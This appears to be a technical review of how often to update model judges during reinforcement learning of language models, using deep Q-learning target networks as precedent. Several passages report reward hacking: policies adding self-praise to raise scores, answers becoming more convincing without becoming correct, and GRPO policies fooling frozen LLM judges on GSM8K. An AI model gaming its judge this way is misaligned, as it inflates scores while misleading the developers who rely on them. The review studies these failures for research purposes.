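# Target networks and periodic refresh schedules as precedent for updating model judges

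## Judges in self-play training and three ways to schedule their updates

A model judge is a machine learning model that scores or ranks another model's answers. Developers of large language models use such judges in training when no program can check an answer and human grading would cost too much, as with essays or advice. The judge scores the model's answers during training, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model changes as it trains, developers must decide whether and when to update the judge. They can keep the original judge throughout, train it alongside the model at every step, or hold it fixed for a while and then replace it with a newer version.

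Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, had a similar problem earlier because the targets a network learned from shifted as it learned. A common remedy is the target network, a delayed copy of the learning network that provides steadier targets. Replacing a judge at intervals is similar, which is one reason to think the middle option might work.

### The training loop

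The *policy* is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions, and here each action is the next piece of text. The *judge* is the model whose scores or preferences serve as the policy's reward.

One kind of judge is a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which one answer is labelled "better". *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. To update such a judge, developers train it on new labelled pairs, adjusting its weights until the better answers score higher.

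A judge can also be an ordinary language model prompted to give a verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging (one answer at a time), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (a ranking of many). These modes can disagree. For example, a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet choose the second in a direct comparison. In another design, one model writes a rubric for each question and another model scores the answers against it.

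One pass through the loop starts with a question, to which the policy writes several answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, sampled eight per question. The judge scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than its siblings:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The algorithm makes the two better answers more probable and the two worse ones less probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Then it moves on to new questions. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

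The policy learns only from score differences within a group of answers, so if all four answers to a question score 0.8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a run that avoids this by forcing a ranking. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and the judge compares neighbours around a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

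A *round* is one cycle of generating answers, judging them and updating the policy. It may contain many gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the policy's weights. The *refresh interval* is the number of gradient steps or rounds between two updates of the judge. The unit matters because one round can contain fifteen steps.

In *self-play* training, copies of a model supply training material for one another. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy, the Challenger, to write hard tasks and another, the Solver, to answer them, while a separate reward model judged the answers. Such setups need few or no human labels, so they have little *outside signal*, meaning information about quality that does not come from the judge's own verdicts, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

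### Frozen, continuously co-trained and refreshed judges

A *frozen judge* keeps the same weights throughout the policy's training. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a reward model on human preferences and then leave it unchanged. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for chemistry models, also freezes its judge, because a shifting reward can destabilise the policy's learning.

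A *continuously co-trained judge* is updated at every, or nearly every, policy step. *Cooper* (2025) is an example. In each iteration, its algorithm scores the policy's answers and builds a new pair of answers for the reward model. A rule confirms the good answer, and an assistant model writes the bad one.

A *refreshed judge* stays fixed for an interval, after which an updated version replaces it. *RemoteZero* (2026), a method for reasoning about geography, judges each round with a frozen copy of the policy produced by the previous round.

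The table shows the schedules over the same 12 rounds, assuming ten policy steps per round. Each number is the version of the judge that scores the answers, starting from version 0.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refreshed every 3 rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
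| Refreshed every round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Continuously co-trained | 0–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–99 | 100–109 | 110–119 |

By round 12, the policy has taken at least 110 steps since the frozen judge last changed. The judge refreshed every three rounds never lags by more than 30 steps. The continuously co-trained judge hardly lags at all, but its scores are hard to compare over time. If the average score rises between steps 40 and 50, the answers may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Under either refreshed schedule, the same judge produces all the scores within an interval, so a developer can compare them directly.

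Labels such as "co-evolving" are a poor guide to these schedules, because they often describe a judge refreshed once per round, even though the term suggests continuous change. Each J-Zero iteration trains the Challenger for 5 steps, the Solver for 15 and the judge for 8, and the judge stays frozen while the other two train. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) makes two policy updates and one reward-model update per round. EvoLM, which has "co-evolved" in its subtitle, alternates 50 policy steps with 50 steps for the rubric writer, and the small model that applies the rubrics never changes. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), which has "co-evolving" in its subtitle, the evaluator's checking procedure changes between rounds, but no weights change.

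Some systems update at every step. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list three forms of co-evolution: joint training inside one model, alternation on a fixed schedule, and interaction at each training step. Their own system instead switches to training the rubric writer when the scores stop separating the answers, so the interval between updates varies.

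### How a schedule can fail

**Judge exploitation**, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation, occurs when the policy's judged score rises but its real quality does not. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes it to reinforcement learning being a strong optimiser, which pushes the policy towards whatever satisfies the scoring function. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where a model learns to predict how a software environment will respond, the policy could raise its score just by inserting self-praise into its predictions.

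Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a subtler case on grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct, according to a hidden answer key not used in this training, stayed near 0.20. On a sample of 128 problems, Zhou also used a frozen copy of the original judge to score wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the inflation disappeared.

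Much of the effect's size comes from the setup. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was far higher, and the gap between judged and true accuracy shrank to roughly 0.09–0.13.

**Judge drift** occurs when an updated judge moves away from the standard it was meant to apply. For example, a judge might score padded answers slightly too high. If its developers let it label its own training pairs, with the top-scoring answer as "better" and the bottom-scoring one as "worse", padded answers will tend to be labelled "better". The next version will then score padding even higher, and nothing in the loop will correct the error. Chu and colleagues warn of this risk and label their pairs by how the answers were made.

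Measured cases are milder. When the reward model in *Mutual-Taught* trained only on comparisons between versions of the policy, its performance fell slightly, and the policy's fell less. A revised judge can also look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. This example shows how a team could update a judge and misread the result, although it involves changes to a prompt and not to weights. It doesn't show that the judge got worse, because there is no score on the full set from before the tuning.

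**Staleness** is a mismatch between the answers the judge was trained on and those the policy now produces. A reward model trained only on an early policy's mediocre answers has to extrapolate to score better ones. Chaudhari and colleagues note that reward models can become miscalibrated at high scores for this reason, and that some developers respond by collecting new human labels on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model.

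A changing policy does not always make a judge stale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, across 25,600 answers per training run. Its calibration error, the typical distance between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 0.074 on the changing policy's answers, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But the questions had checkable answers, so a judge of essays might not do as well.

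An **evaluation ceiling** is the quality level above which a judge can no longer tell better answers from worse. For example, a judge might be able to spot a broken proof but not tell an elegant proof from one that is merely sound. Once all of the policy's proofs are sound, they would all get the same score, such as 0.95, and the advantages would vanish. In J-Zero, a version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, which Chu and colleagues attribute to such a ceiling.

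Tied scores alone do not prove that a judge has reached its ceiling. Chen and colleagues trained a model on EvoLM's alternating schedule and measured the share of questions on which every answer received the same score. It stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. This measure does not show whether the rubrics had stopped separating the answers or the policy was writing nearly the same answer each time. Recent examples can bring a stale judge up to date, but they may do nothing for a judge that has reached its ceiling and cannot recognise better work.

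### Rewards, value estimates and bootstrapping

In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is the number that a learner receives after acting, and a *value estimate* is a learned prediction of the total reward still to come from a given situation. In a maze whose only reward is 10 points at the exit, a square near the exit should have a high value even though stepping on it earns nothing. Many algorithms train one estimate on another, which is called *bootstrapping*, instead of waiting until the learner leaves the maze to correct its estimates. If the learner steps from square A to square B, the target for A is the reward for the step plus the estimate for B, multiplied by a discount for delay. With no reward for the step, an estimate of 8 for B and a discount of 0.9, the target for A is 7.2. Any error in B's estimate passes to A, and A's target changes whenever B's estimate does, even if the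 maze stays the same. If one network produces both estimates, an update that corrects A can also change B's estimate, which moves the target for A again.

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so it doesn't need a learned value estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does use one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. In a GRPO system, any moving target therefore has to come from the judge. Freezing the judge removes that movement, but the policy can then exploit fixed flaws, outgrow the judge's training data and reach the limit of the judge's ability. A judge trained continuously alongside the policy can keep up with it, but the judge's standard may drift with every update. A judge refreshed every few rounds might avoid both sets of failures, or it might suffer a milder form of each.

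## Target networks in deep reinforcement learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Once the estimates are accurate, the learner only has to choose the action with the highest estimate. In a small maze, the algorithm can store its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. A video game has far too many situations for a table, so deep Q-learning trains a neural network, with weights w, to produce the estimates.

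After each action, the learner observes a reward r and the next situation s′. It combines them into a target, y:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′; w) over all actions a′)

Here γ is the discount, a number below 1. The loss is the squared gap between the target and the current estimate:

loss = (y − Q(s, a; w))²

A gradient step then moves the estimate towards the target. If α is the step size (with a factor of 2 absorbed into it) and ∇Q is the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, the step is:

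w ← w + α × (y − Q(s, a; w)) × ∇Q(s, a; w)

### Why the target moves

The gradient step treats y as a fixed number, but y also depends on w. In the earlier maze example, an estimate of 8 for square B gave square A a target of 7.2. If A's estimate is 6, the gap is 1.2. A gradient step that raises A's estimate to 6.3 might also raise B's, say from 8 to 8.4. A's target would then rise to 7.56 and the gap would grow to 1.26, even though A's estimate moved in the right direction. If this keeps happening, both estimates can climb far above any reward the maze contains.

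Changing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. Brunskill (2022) notes in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* that Q-learning converges to the correct values with a table but can diverge with a network, because consecutive experiences resemble each other and the targets keep changing. Parr (2025) recounts in *DQN and Atari Games* that researchers spent about 20 years trying to repeat the success of TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program, in other domains, but often ended up with bad policies or with weights that grew towards infinity.

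Taking the highest estimate adds another source of error, because it favours actions whose values the network overestimates. Bootstrapping then passes these overestimates on to earlier situations. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), they can lead to a worse policy when they are larger for some situations than for others.

### Hard and soft updates

Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They made two additions to Q-learning. The first was a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which the algorithm draws random batches, so that it no longer trains on long runs of similar experiences. The second was the target network, whose separate weights, w⁻, supply the estimate in the target:

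y = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′; w⁻) over all actions a′)

Gradient steps change only the live weights, w. Every k steps, a *hard update* copies them across:

w⁻ ← w

The network trains toward fixed targets between copies. In the maze, the delayed copy's value for B is still 8 after the first gradient step, so A's target stays at 7.2 and the gap between A's value and its target narrows from 1.2 to 0.9.

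In Brunskill's version of the algorithm, the learner takes one action and trains on one batch per step, so the interval is the same number whether measured in actions or batches. CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning implementations, lists 10,000 as the 2015 setting and uses 1,000 in its own Atari version. The two versions also use different optimisers and learning rates, so the change doesn't show that a shorter interval works better. Brunskill explains that the second copy doubles the memory needed for weights but not the computation, since the algorithm has to evaluate the next situation with some network anyway.

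Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the occasional copy with a *soft update* at every step:

w⁻ ← τw + (1 − τ)w⁻

The mixing rate τ is the share of each updated target weight that comes from the live network. Lillicrap and colleagues set it to 0.001, so each update keeps 99.9% of the old copy. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), handles tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. It has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. The critic's training target depends on both networks, and they found that they needed delayed copies of both to train the critic without divergence.

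Hard and soft updates delay the target network's weights differently. With a hard update every 10,000 steps, the delayed weights are 0 to 9,999 steps old, or about 5,000 on average, and the targets jump at each copy. With a soft update at a mixing rate of 0.001, the delayed weights are a weighted average of past live weights. Their average age is about 1,000 steps once training is well under way, and half of the total weighting falls on the most recent 693 steps or so. The targets move gradually at every step. The same soft update rule can maintain a judge as a slow average of the policy.

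Soft updates remain in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses DDPG with a mixing rate of 0.005 to train controllers for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. At that rate, roughly the last 138 steps make up half of the weighting in the target network's average.

### Results with and without a target network

Mnih and colleagues also trained versions of DQN with the replay buffer, the target network or both switched off. The table shows the game scores as Brunskill reports them. Parr reports the same scores, apart from small rounding differences.

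| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

The target network raised the score in every game, with or without replay. Adding it to replay raised the score by 21% in Enduro, by about 32% in Breakout and Space Invaders, and by 82% in River Raid, and multiplied the score by 3.5 in Seaquest. Replay usually had a larger effect, and Seaquest was the only game in which the target network alone beat replay alone. In Breakout, adding replay to a version with a target network raised the score from 10 to 317.

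This is a small ablation, with one score for each combination and no measure of variation between runs. It compares using a target network with using none, but it doesn't compare refresh intervals, so it can't show that 10,000 steps was a good choice.

Lillicrap and colleagues covered more tasks, comparing DDPG with an older algorithm that had a replay buffer and batch normalisation but no target networks. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using the averages of each batch. They trained each version five times per task and scaled the scores so that random actions score 0 and a planning program with full access to the simulated physics scores 1. DDPG had the higher average in 26 of 27 environments when it received compact measurements, such as joint angles, instead of pixels. In the simulated cheetah task, it averaged 0.903, compared with −0.008 for the older algorithm.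 The exception was a simple reaching task that both versions solved.

The older algorithm's best runs scored far higher than its averages. On a task that required moving a cart to a fixed position, it averaged 0.343, but its best run reached 1.216. On a task with a robot arm and a falling block, it averaged −0.080, and its best run reached 1.260. Learning without a target network could therefore succeed on these tasks, but not reliably.

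### When a delay makes learning stable

A learner with a single weight shows how the delay works. Two situations alternate for ever and neither gives any reward, so the true value of both is 0. The learner values the first at w and the second at −w, which means that it reaches the right answer only when w is 0. Let the discount be 0.9 and the step size 1.2. The target for the first situation is 0.9 times the delayed estimate for the second, or −0.9w⁻, so a step gives:

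w ← w + 1.2 × (−0.9w⁻ − w) = −0.2w − 1.08w⁻

Updating the second situation gives the same formula, because every sign flips twice.

With a refresh at every step (k = 1), w⁻ equals w and each step multiplies the weight by −1.28. A weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.28, then 1.64, then −2.10, growing in magnitude without limit. With a refresh every two steps (k = 2), the first step still takes the weight from 1 to −1.28, past the target of −0.9. The target then stays at −0.9 for the second step, which corrects most of the overshoot and brings the weight to −0.824. The weight is smaller in magnitude at each refresh, so learning converges.

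| Steps between refreshes (k) | Weight multiplied at each refresh by | Steps until the weight is below 1% of its start, measured at refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.28 | never |
| 2 | −0.824 | 48 |
| 3 | −0.915 | 156 |
| 10 | −0.900 | 440 |
| 100 | −0.900 | 4,400 |

After about ten steps, the learner has fitted the current target almost perfectly, and more steps achieve almost nothing until the next refresh. Each refresh still shrinks the weight by only 10%, so an interval ten times longer makes learning take ten times as long.

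A smaller step size would also solve the problem. With a step size of 0.5, an ordinary step with no delay multiplies the weight by 0.05, which shrinks it far faster than in any row of the table. In this example, the target network compensates for steps that are too large.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) give a general account of this effect in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They study policy evaluation, in which the learner estimates the values of a fixed policy and the target contains no maximum. Refreshing the target after every gradient step (k = 1) gives ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning. Solving each fitting problem completely before refreshing the target gives fitted policy evaluation. A target network with a finite refresh interval longer than one step lies between the two.

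In the one-weight example, a short formula describes everything in between. Let F be the factor by which a complete fit multiplies the weight, which is −0.9 here. Then one refresh multiplies it by:

F + (1 − α)^k × (1 − F)

The second term is the part of the fit that the learner hasn't finished. If the step size is between 0 and 2, this term shrinks as k grows, leaving only F. The delay can therefore make learning about as stable as the complete fit would, but making the delay very long adds no further stability.

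Fellows and colleagues derive a similar bound for networks with many weights. One refresh multiplies the expected error by at most

C = q^(k−1) × J_TD + (1 + q^(k−1)) × J_fit

plus a term for noise. J_TD is the most by which an ordinary TD step can multiply the error, J_fit bounds the same thing for a complete fit, and q is the largest fraction of the fitting error that can survive one gradient step. If C is below 1, the error shrinks from refresh to refresh until only the noise is left. Take J_TD = 1.5, J_fit = 0.85 and q = 0.9. At k = 1 the bound is 3.2, which is looser than the 1.5 already known for a TD step. It falls as k grows and first drops below 1 at k = 28. But C can never fall below J_fit. If a complete fit might enlarge the error, no interval brings the guarantee back.

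The delay helps only when the step size stays above zero, as it usually does in practice. If the step size shrinks towards zero over training, convergence depends only on the ordinary TD update, whatever the value of k. With a constant step size and noisy data, the weights settle into a region around the solution instead of reaching it exactly. A larger k can widen that region, so Fellows and colleagues recommend keeping k as small as stability allows.

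#### A case that no interval can fix

A second one-weight learner shows what happens when the complete fit is unstable. It values one situation at w and the next at 2w. There is still no reward, so the correct weight is 0, but the learner only ever updates the first situation. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w⁻ = 1.8w⁻. With a step size of 0.1, each step is:

w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w⁻ − w) = 0.9w + 0.18w⁻

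With a refresh every step (k = 1), the weight grows by a factor of 1.08 per step, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 steps. At k = 10, it grows by a factor of 1.52 per refresh, or about 1.043 per step, and reaches about 66 after 100 steps. At k = 100, it is only 1.8 at the first refresh but about 357 after 1,000 steps. Each complete fit multiplies the weight by 1.8, so a longer interval slows the growth without stopping it. The same is true of a soft update. With a mixing rate of 0.001, the weight eventually grows by about 0.08% per step. Judges may not face a comparable condition, since their verdicts need not come from bootstrapping.

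The trouble comes from combining estimates that share weights, bootstrapping, and experience that doesn't match the behaviour the learner is evaluating. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. If the learner also updated the second situation, using a target based on what follows it, the errors there could lower the weight again.

Learning with a target network can converge despite the deadly triad. Fellows and colleagues tested a target network on Baird's counterexample, a standard problem built to make TD learning diverge. There are no rewards, and the learner can represent the correct values. It samples every state equally often, although the policy it evaluates always moves to one particular state and stays there. With a step size of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, learning diverged when the target network was updated every gradient step, and diverged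 more slowly when it was updated every 5 or 10 steps. It converged at intervals of 500 steps or more, so testing only intervals of 1, 5 and 10 might have suggested that target networks don't help.

Fellows and colleagues also propose a regularisation penalty that is zero whenever the live and delayed weights agree, so it doesn't change the solution. They prove that some setting of the penalty always meets their stability condition for the complete fit, but the second one-weight learner shows that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee convergence. Just after a refresh the two weights agree, so the penalty is zero and the first step still increases w. If the remaining steps settle, they settle above w⁻, and the next refresh starts from that higher value. For this learner, a setting that meets the stability condition makes the gradient steps themselves diverge, which violates another assumption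 of their convergence theorem.

According to Fellows and colleagues, the convergence proof in *Breaking the deadly triad with a target network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) covers linear models, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. It uses projection steps that keep both sets of weights within bounds, and a penalty that changes both the update and the solution, so the learner may converge to different values from those ordinary TD learning seeks.

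#### Periodic refresh with a table

Lee and He (2020), in *Periodic Q-Learning*, analyse full Q-learning, including the maximum, with a table instead of a network. The live table learns from a frozen copy for a set number of steps, and then the copy is refreshed with the live values. Suppose the typical fitting error left before each refresh is at most e. After T refreshes, the largest error in the table is, on average, at most:

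e / (1 − γ) + γ^T × (the starting error)

With a discount of 0.9, a fitting error of 0.01 and a starting error of 10, the bound after 44 refreshes is about 0.2. Roughly half comes from the starting error, which further refreshes will remove. The other half comes from incomplete fitting, and reducing it requires longer intervals between refreshes, with step sizes that shrink as the fit proceeds. A training budget therefore has to allow for both frequent refreshes and thorough fitting.

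This simple structure lets Lee and He prove a much better guarantee than the one they cite for standard Q-learning. If the learner samples all pairs of situation and action equally often, the experience it needs grows no faster than the cube of the number of pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a discount of 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound for standard Q-learning grows with roughly the 46th power. Both figures are upper limits from proofs, and the standard Q-learning bound assumes a particular schedule of step sizes. They show that periodic refresh is easier to analyse, but not that it learns faster by anything like that margin.

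The analysis also excludes the hardest cases, because a table has no shared weights and Lee and He assume that the learner samples every pair with positive probability. That assumption rules out the learner that never updates its second situation. Their earlier paper, *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019), studies periodic refresh for TD learning, which reduces to the ordinary algorithm when the target is refreshed at every step. According to Fellows and colleagues, the paper's results for linear models require data from the policy being evaluated and a nearly perfect fit between refreshes.

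### The cost of delay and methods without a target network

A target network slows the spread of new information. If the learner discovers a reward at the end of a corridor, it can update its value estimate for the square before the reward at once, but the estimate for the square before that won't reflect the reward until the delayed copy includes the first change. With hard updates, the reward's effect can move back only about one square per refresh. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that their delayed copies might slow learning in this way, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed the loss.

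*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of less frequent refreshes on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Making DQN's refresh interval ten times longer lowered its mean score by about 23%, from 0.292 to 0.226. The score summarises performance over all of training, so slow learning lowers it even if the final policy is good. The drop is much smaller than the tenfold slowdown in the one-weight example, where the learner finished fitting each target long before the next refresh.

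To reduce this harm, the same paper proposes drawing more past experiences than needed and selecting those whose delayed targets are better aligned with the live network's estimates. With this selection, DQN scored 0.420 at the normal interval and 0.411 at the longer one. This suggests that much of the harm comes from particular out-of-date targets, which an algorithm can avoid without refreshing the whole copy more often.

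*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) presents PQN, a version of Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size, and ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The paper includes a proof that these two measures can stabilise TD learning.

The second one-weight learner shows why a penalty on the weights can work where delay fails. Add a pull towards zero equal to the weight itself, and refresh at every step:

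w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w − w) = 0.98w

The weight now shrinks by 2% per step without a delayed copy. The correct weight in this example is zero, so the penalty does no harm. But in a problem with real rewards, too strong a penalty would hold the estimates below their true values.

PQN trained about 50 times faster than the traditional DQN pipeline on Atari and used 26 gigabytes less memory. Most of these gains came from changes other than dropping the target network. The traditional pipeline runs a single game on the main processor while the network trains on a graphics processor, whereas PQN relies heavily on parallel computation on the graphics processor. PQN saves memory by removing the replay buffer. It still shows that a deep Q-learning algorithm can perform well without a target network if something else keeps its estimates under control.

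CrossQ, a 2024 algorithm for continuous control, also drops the target network and uses batch normalisation. The algorithm that did so poorly against DDPG in 2015 had the same combination. One difference is that CrossQ passes the current and next situations through the critic together in one batch, so the same averages rescale both the estimate and its target.

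## The case for a frozen judge

A frozen judge keeps the training target fixed, whereas a target network only makes it change more slowly. Deep Q-learning cannot freeze its target network permanently, because the learner would keep training on targets computed from its first estimates, which are mostly wrong. A judge's verdicts need not depend on the policy's own estimates, so a frozen judge can still supply a usable reward.

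### A reward that stays the same

With a frozen judge, the policy's average score is a fixed function of the policy's weights, so every gradient step optimizes the same function. If the judge changes too, a step that raised the score under one version may lower it under the next. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* justifies freezing on the grounds that a shifting reward makes it unclear which of the policy's choices earned the score and may keep training from settling.

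The method trains chemistry models on tasks that run in both directions, such as predicting a reaction's products from its ingredients or its ingredients from its products. It starts with two copies of one model, a policy and a frozen judge. The policy turns an input into an output, and the judge, prompted for the reverse task, computes how probable the original input is given that output. The reward is the average log-probability per input token, so an output scores well if the judge could recover the input from it.

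The paper calls the frozen judge a control variable, because any rise in the score must then come from the policy. Let S(j, p) be the average score that judge j gives to the answers of policy p. If both change during training, the total change in the score has two parts:

change due to the policy = S(new judge, new policy) − S(new judge, old policy)

change due to the judge = S(new judge, old policy) − S(old judge, old policy)

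Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after both the policy and the judge are updated, and the new judge gives the old policy's answers an average of 0.66. The policy then accounts for 0.04 of the rise, and a more lenient judge accounts for 0.06. With a frozen judge, none of the rise can come from a change in the judge. Two runs with different learning rates are also directly comparable if the same judge scored both.

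Freezing the judge makes it simpler to tell whether a score changed because the answers changed or because the judge did. A developer who updates the judge can still separate the two effects by saving old answers and scoring them again with the new judge. Either method explains only changes in the judged score, which may rise without any gain in quality.

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* doesn't include a run with a moving judge, so its good results don't show that one would have been less stable. It names alternating updates and an exponential moving average (the soft update used for target networks) as promising alternatives for future work. Its iterative version already updates the judge, but only between phases of training. After each phase, the improved model becomes both the new policy and the new judge for the reverse task.

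Freezing also rules out judge drift. If the policy starts to pad its answers, a frozen judge will score padding as it did on the first day. But the judge's error rate can still change, because the policy produces the answers being judged. At first, a judge might accept only the 10% of wrong answers that share a well-hidden flaw. If the policy learns to make only that kind of mistake, the same judge will accept every wrong answer.

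### Improving the judge before freezing it

Developers need to validate a frozen judge only once, so they can spend their labelled data on improving it before training begins. Teng, Cai and An (2026) followed this plan in *JET* for software agents that shop on WebShop, a simulated website. Their judge is a program that extracts evidence from a record of the agent's actions, asks a language model for an assessment and adjusts the score. A coding model rewrote the judge over 20 rounds, using 500 clothing tasks with known rewards. On 300 other clothing tasks, the average error of its predicted rewards fell from 0.148 to 0.117.

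Teng and colleagues then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of rewriting the agent's program on tasks outside clothing. Starting from a basic program, the agent reached an average true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 under a fixed-rubric judge that had never learned from labelled tasks. On shopping tasks not used in the search, it fully succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 37.2% under the fixed-rubric judge. These are averages over five runs, and the adaptation scores varied considerably between runs.

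The judge was less accurate outside clothing, with an average error of 0.17–0.18. Its final choice was still the best program each search had produced, because choosing well depends on ranking the programs correctly, not on predicting their exact rewards. In a second test, where a controller pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the judge worked out the exact scoring rule from the block's visible position, so a later update could not have improved its accuracy.

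Both tests kept the scoring rule the same when the tasks changed, which favours a frozen judge. Both judges in the comparison were frozen, so the result supports improving a judge before freezing it, but doesn't show that freezing it works better than continuing to update it. The 40 rounds of program rewriting changed no model's weights and gave less opportunity to exploit a judge's flaws than reinforcement learning can.

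Validation can mislead if the data are too narrow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that matched human labels far less often outside its small tuning set.

### A fixed target for exploitation

The main objection to freezing a judge is that it gives the policy unlimited attempts to exploit the same flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that optimising against a learned reward model first improves true quality and then harms it. The harm was smaller with larger reward models.

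In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how quickly policies exploit frozen judges that are prompted language models. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang trained them in 12 pairings with eight judges, using GRPO with 64 answers per step and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

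Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The *fooled fraction* then measures how much of the judge's remaining ability to reject wrong answers has disappeared:

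fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at the start. A fooled fraction of 0.3 means it accepts about 49% of them, and a fraction of 1 means it accepts all of them.

Across the 12 pairings, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after an average of 13 to 49 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, whose accuracy started at 33%.

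| Judge | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 0.82 | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 0.37 | 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 0.83 | 11% | 60% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.67 | 30% | 60% → 88% |
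| OLMo-2 1B | 13 | 0.99 | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17 | 0.85 | 21% | 59% → 94% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply, though the evidence for OLMo-2 is borderline. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with values ranging from 0.37 to 0.85.

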